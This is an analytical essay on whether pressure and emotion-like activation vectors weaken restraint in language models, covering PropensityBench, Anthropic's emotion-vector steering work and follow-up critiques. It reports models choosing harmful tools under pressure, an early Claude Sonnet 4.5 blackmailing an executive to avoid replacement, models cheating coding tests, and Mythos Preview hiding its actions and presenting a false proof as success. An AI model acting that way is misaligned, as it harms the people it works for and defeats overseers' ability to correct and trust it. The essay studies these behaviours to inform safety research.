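Stated pressure, such as a deadline, differs from most laboratory stressors because it gives an agent a reason to take a forbidden shortcut. Ice water gives a participant no reason to press a key when she should stop, so any change in how well she stops comes from her own condition. By contrast, an accountant who feels calm might still falsify a figure to keep her job, and we would explain her behaviour by what she stood to lose.

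### Putting agents under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested how pressure affects an agent's choice between a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which can complete the task. The instructions warn the agent against the harmful tool and explain what damage it would do. Whenever the agent calls the safe tool correctly, it gets an error message attributing the failure to the software behind the tool, so an agent that keeps choosing the safe tool fails repeatedly.

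The benchmark has 979 scenarios on cybersecurity, dangerous biology, dangerous chemistry, or models spreading copies of themselves. Sehwag and colleagues paired each scenario with each of six kinds of pressure, which made 5,874 tasks. The pressures concern time, money, scarce resources, the agent's own survival, opportunities to gain power, and whether anyone is evaluating the agent.

The four highlighted models all chose harmful tools significantly more often under high pressure than under none, and the rate rose as the pressure increased. OpenAI's o3 chose harmful tools least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often, with a score of 79.0% under pressure. All four models date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to current models.

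o4-mini's score also rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave harmful tools innocent names, such as "enable_direct_log_access_mode" instead of "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access". The tools' functions and the warnings about them stayed the same. Much of o4-mini's restraint therefore seems to have depended on alarming names, and without them the model may often have failed to recognize the harm. The effect of pressure is more likely to reflect weaker restraint itself, because the names and warnings don't change as pressure increases.

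But as in the stop-signal task, a higher failure rate doesn't show that restraint has weakened. Pressure could give an agent a stronger motive to finish the task while its reluctance to do harm stays the same. Sehwag and colleagues justify their design with research showing that people generally avoid harmful acts except under acute stress or strong incentives, and their pressure messages can supply both.

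Researchers could separate the effects of stress and incentives by adding stressful text that gives the agent nothing to gain from using the harmful tool, such as a supervisor's abusive complaints about an unrelated project. They could also state the same incentive in a calm message of equal length. If only the incentive affected the agent's behavior, the results would provide little evidence about stress.

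### Desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most direct study of emotions inside a model is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026). It looked for representations of 171 emotion concepts, from "happy" to "desperate", in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences it. Then they fed the stories back in and recorded the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is

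v_e = ā_e − ā,

where ā_e is the average activation over the stories about that emotion and ā is the average across all the emotions. If one of the numbers in the activations averages 5 in the desperate stories and 2 overall, that entry in the "desperate" vector is 3. The researchers also removed patterns that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text, because these could make a vector respond to something other than emotion.

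The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In a prompt where a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the researchers changed only the stated dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active. The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, as the model runs.

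In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. According to Anthropic's own summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does so.

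In the other evaluation, the model has to write code that meets impossible requirements, but it can cheat with a solution that passes the tests without solving the real problem. On one such task, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheating solution passed the tests.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on code |
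|---|---|---|
| More "desperate" | More frequent | More frequent, sometimes with no visible emotion |
| More "calm" | Less frequent | Less frequent |
| Less "calm" | Particularly extreme replies | More frequent, with emotional outbursts |
| Moderately more "anger" | More frequent | – |
| Much more "anger" | The model told the whole company about the affair | – |
| Less "nervous" | More frequent | – |

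Reducing "calm" made the model cheat more, and its text included capitals and deliberation about whether to cheat. Increasing "desperate" raised cheating by just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning was composed and methodical. A developer who watched only for signs of distress in a model's text would miss these cases.

The steering results show that the vectors have a causal effect on restraint, which researchers could not establish just by observing changes in their activation. They also suggest that unpleasant emotions don't all affect restraint in the same direction, since blackmail increased with more desperation but also with less nervousness.

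### An emotion or a situation

Stories about desperate people are usually also about people with few options left. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that a vector derived from these stories might therefore represent the situation instead of the emotion. Steering with such a vector would still change behaviour if the situation and the emotion usually occur together in human writing.

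Peiris bases much of the argument on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In tests of destructive actions by agents, vectors for positive emotions made those actions more frequent. Vectors for negative emotions made them less frequent, as did vectors for personality traits such as perfectionism. Peiris suggests that paranoia and perfectionism both put the model into a context that calls for care.

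In another episode, Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during its real attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented the incorrect proof. Peiris finds this hard to explain by emotion, since the model had achieved nothing, but a person who wrongly thinks she has succeeded is satisfied too. Peiris also argues that a model driven by desperation should sound desperate, but desperate people can work quietly.

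The objection to the method is stronger, and Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the stories may affect their emotion vectors. Peiris proposes a test using episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done. Other tools found internal features related to concealment in those episodes. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while those features were active, monitoring emotions would miss some of the behaviour that matters most.

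In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) asks what it means to call such representations "functional emotions", as Anthropic does. A representation can change a model's behavior without serving the functions that emotions serve in people and animals.

The model's emotion vectors also lack the persistence of human stress. Schwabe and colleagues waited half an hour after the stressor before starting the stop-signal task because cortisol peaks at about that time. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage. The same vector can represent the feelings of a user, a character in a story, or the assistant, and its activation may change as soon as the text moves on. The model can still use earlier text, so an upsetting message may continue to affect it, but the researchers found no evidence of a lasting emotional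 state in its activations.

### Willingness and hidden skill

These experiments measure what a model tends to do and reveal little about capabilities that safety training might have hidden. *PropensityBench* supplies the harmful capability as a simulated tool, and Sehwag and colleagues point out that the models couldn't carry out the harmful actions unaided. Blackmail requires a model to write a threatening email, which takes no more skill than writing a polite one.

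The third premise is that restraint can fail while the harmful competence stays intact. The evidence on stress therefore supports only the first half, that restraint can fail, and even there the cause might be a stronger motive rather than weaker restraint. Cheating on code comes closest to testing both halves, because the model had the skill to find shortcuts that passed the tests. But finding a shortcut is an ordinary programming skill, and the model sometimes used it without any steering.

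Under strong "anger" steering, the model told everyone about the affair and so gave up its only leverage. Its competence at blackmail had failed along with its restraint, but looking only at whether the model behaved badly would reveal just the failure of restraint. Under milder steering or pressure, researchers would need a dissociation test to tell the two failures apart.

### Copying people under pressure

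Models learn from human writing, in which many people lie, cheat or lash out under pressure. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors come largely from pretraining, and they compare the assistant to a character that the model writes about. A model that resorts to blackmail when it faces replacement may be continuing a kind of story it learned from human writing.

If so, a match between models and people wouldn't show that they share a mechanism. A sober actor playing a drunk slurs his words, and studying him would tell us how people think drunks behave, but not what alcohol does to the brain. Peiris applies similar reasoning to a study by Payne in which three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Peiris suggests that most such crises in the training data end in escalation, so the models may simply have completed the pattern.

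A model that copies descriptions of people under stress might behave differently from one that shares the human mechanism, because people don't always behave as others describe them. Stress is commonly believed to weaken self-control in general, but the meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues suggests that it weakens one kind of inhibition and strengthens another. A model that copies descriptions should therefore become less restrained in every way, while one that shares the mechanism should show the split. The results from *PropensityBench* look more like a general loss of restraint, although choosing a forbidden tool is very different from cancelling a key press. Researchers could run the written Stroop and go/no-go tasks from *CogBattery* under stated pressure, but the comparison won't be decisive until psychologists know whether the split in people is real.

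Reinforcement learning is another possible explanation, besides a shared mechanism and copying. If a model was rewarded for passing tests, even by cheating, it may have learned to try a shortcut after several honest attempts fail. This habit would look like giving in to stress, but the model would not have learned it from stories about stressed people. The habit could also be part of why OpenAI's long-running model kept looking for ways around restrictions.

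Later training may make models resemble people less. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They measured how much probability each model gave to what each participant did. In almost every comparison, pretrained models predicted people better than versions with further training. The average drop was d = 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason.

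These differences are small but have grown. In the Qwen family, the loss from instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The pretrained Qwen models became better at predicting people over the same period, so instruction training accounts for the widening gap. If this continues, human psychology will become a less reliable guide to how finished models behave, even if it describes their pretrained versions well.

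The finding doesn't rule out copying under pressure. Binz and colleagues tested how well a model predicts a participant's next response, whereas the blackmail and tool experiments test how the assistant itself acts. A model could become worse at predicting people and still follow a human script when it acts. The average also covers hundreds of experiments on many subjects, and Binz and colleagues did not test safety training alone. Further training doesn't always make models less human-like, either. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on records of human behaviour, predicted people's responses on unseen tasks better than it did before fine-tuning (d = 0.28).

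A more direct test would put a pretrained model and its safety-trained version under the same pressure. If models imitate the stressed people in their training text, the pretrained version should already become less restrained under pressure. If the effect appears only after further training, the rewards in that training are a more likely cause. Sofroniew and colleagues' results suggest both stages contribute. The emotion vectors come from pretraining, and later training made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "exasperated" less active in Claude Sonnet 4.5.
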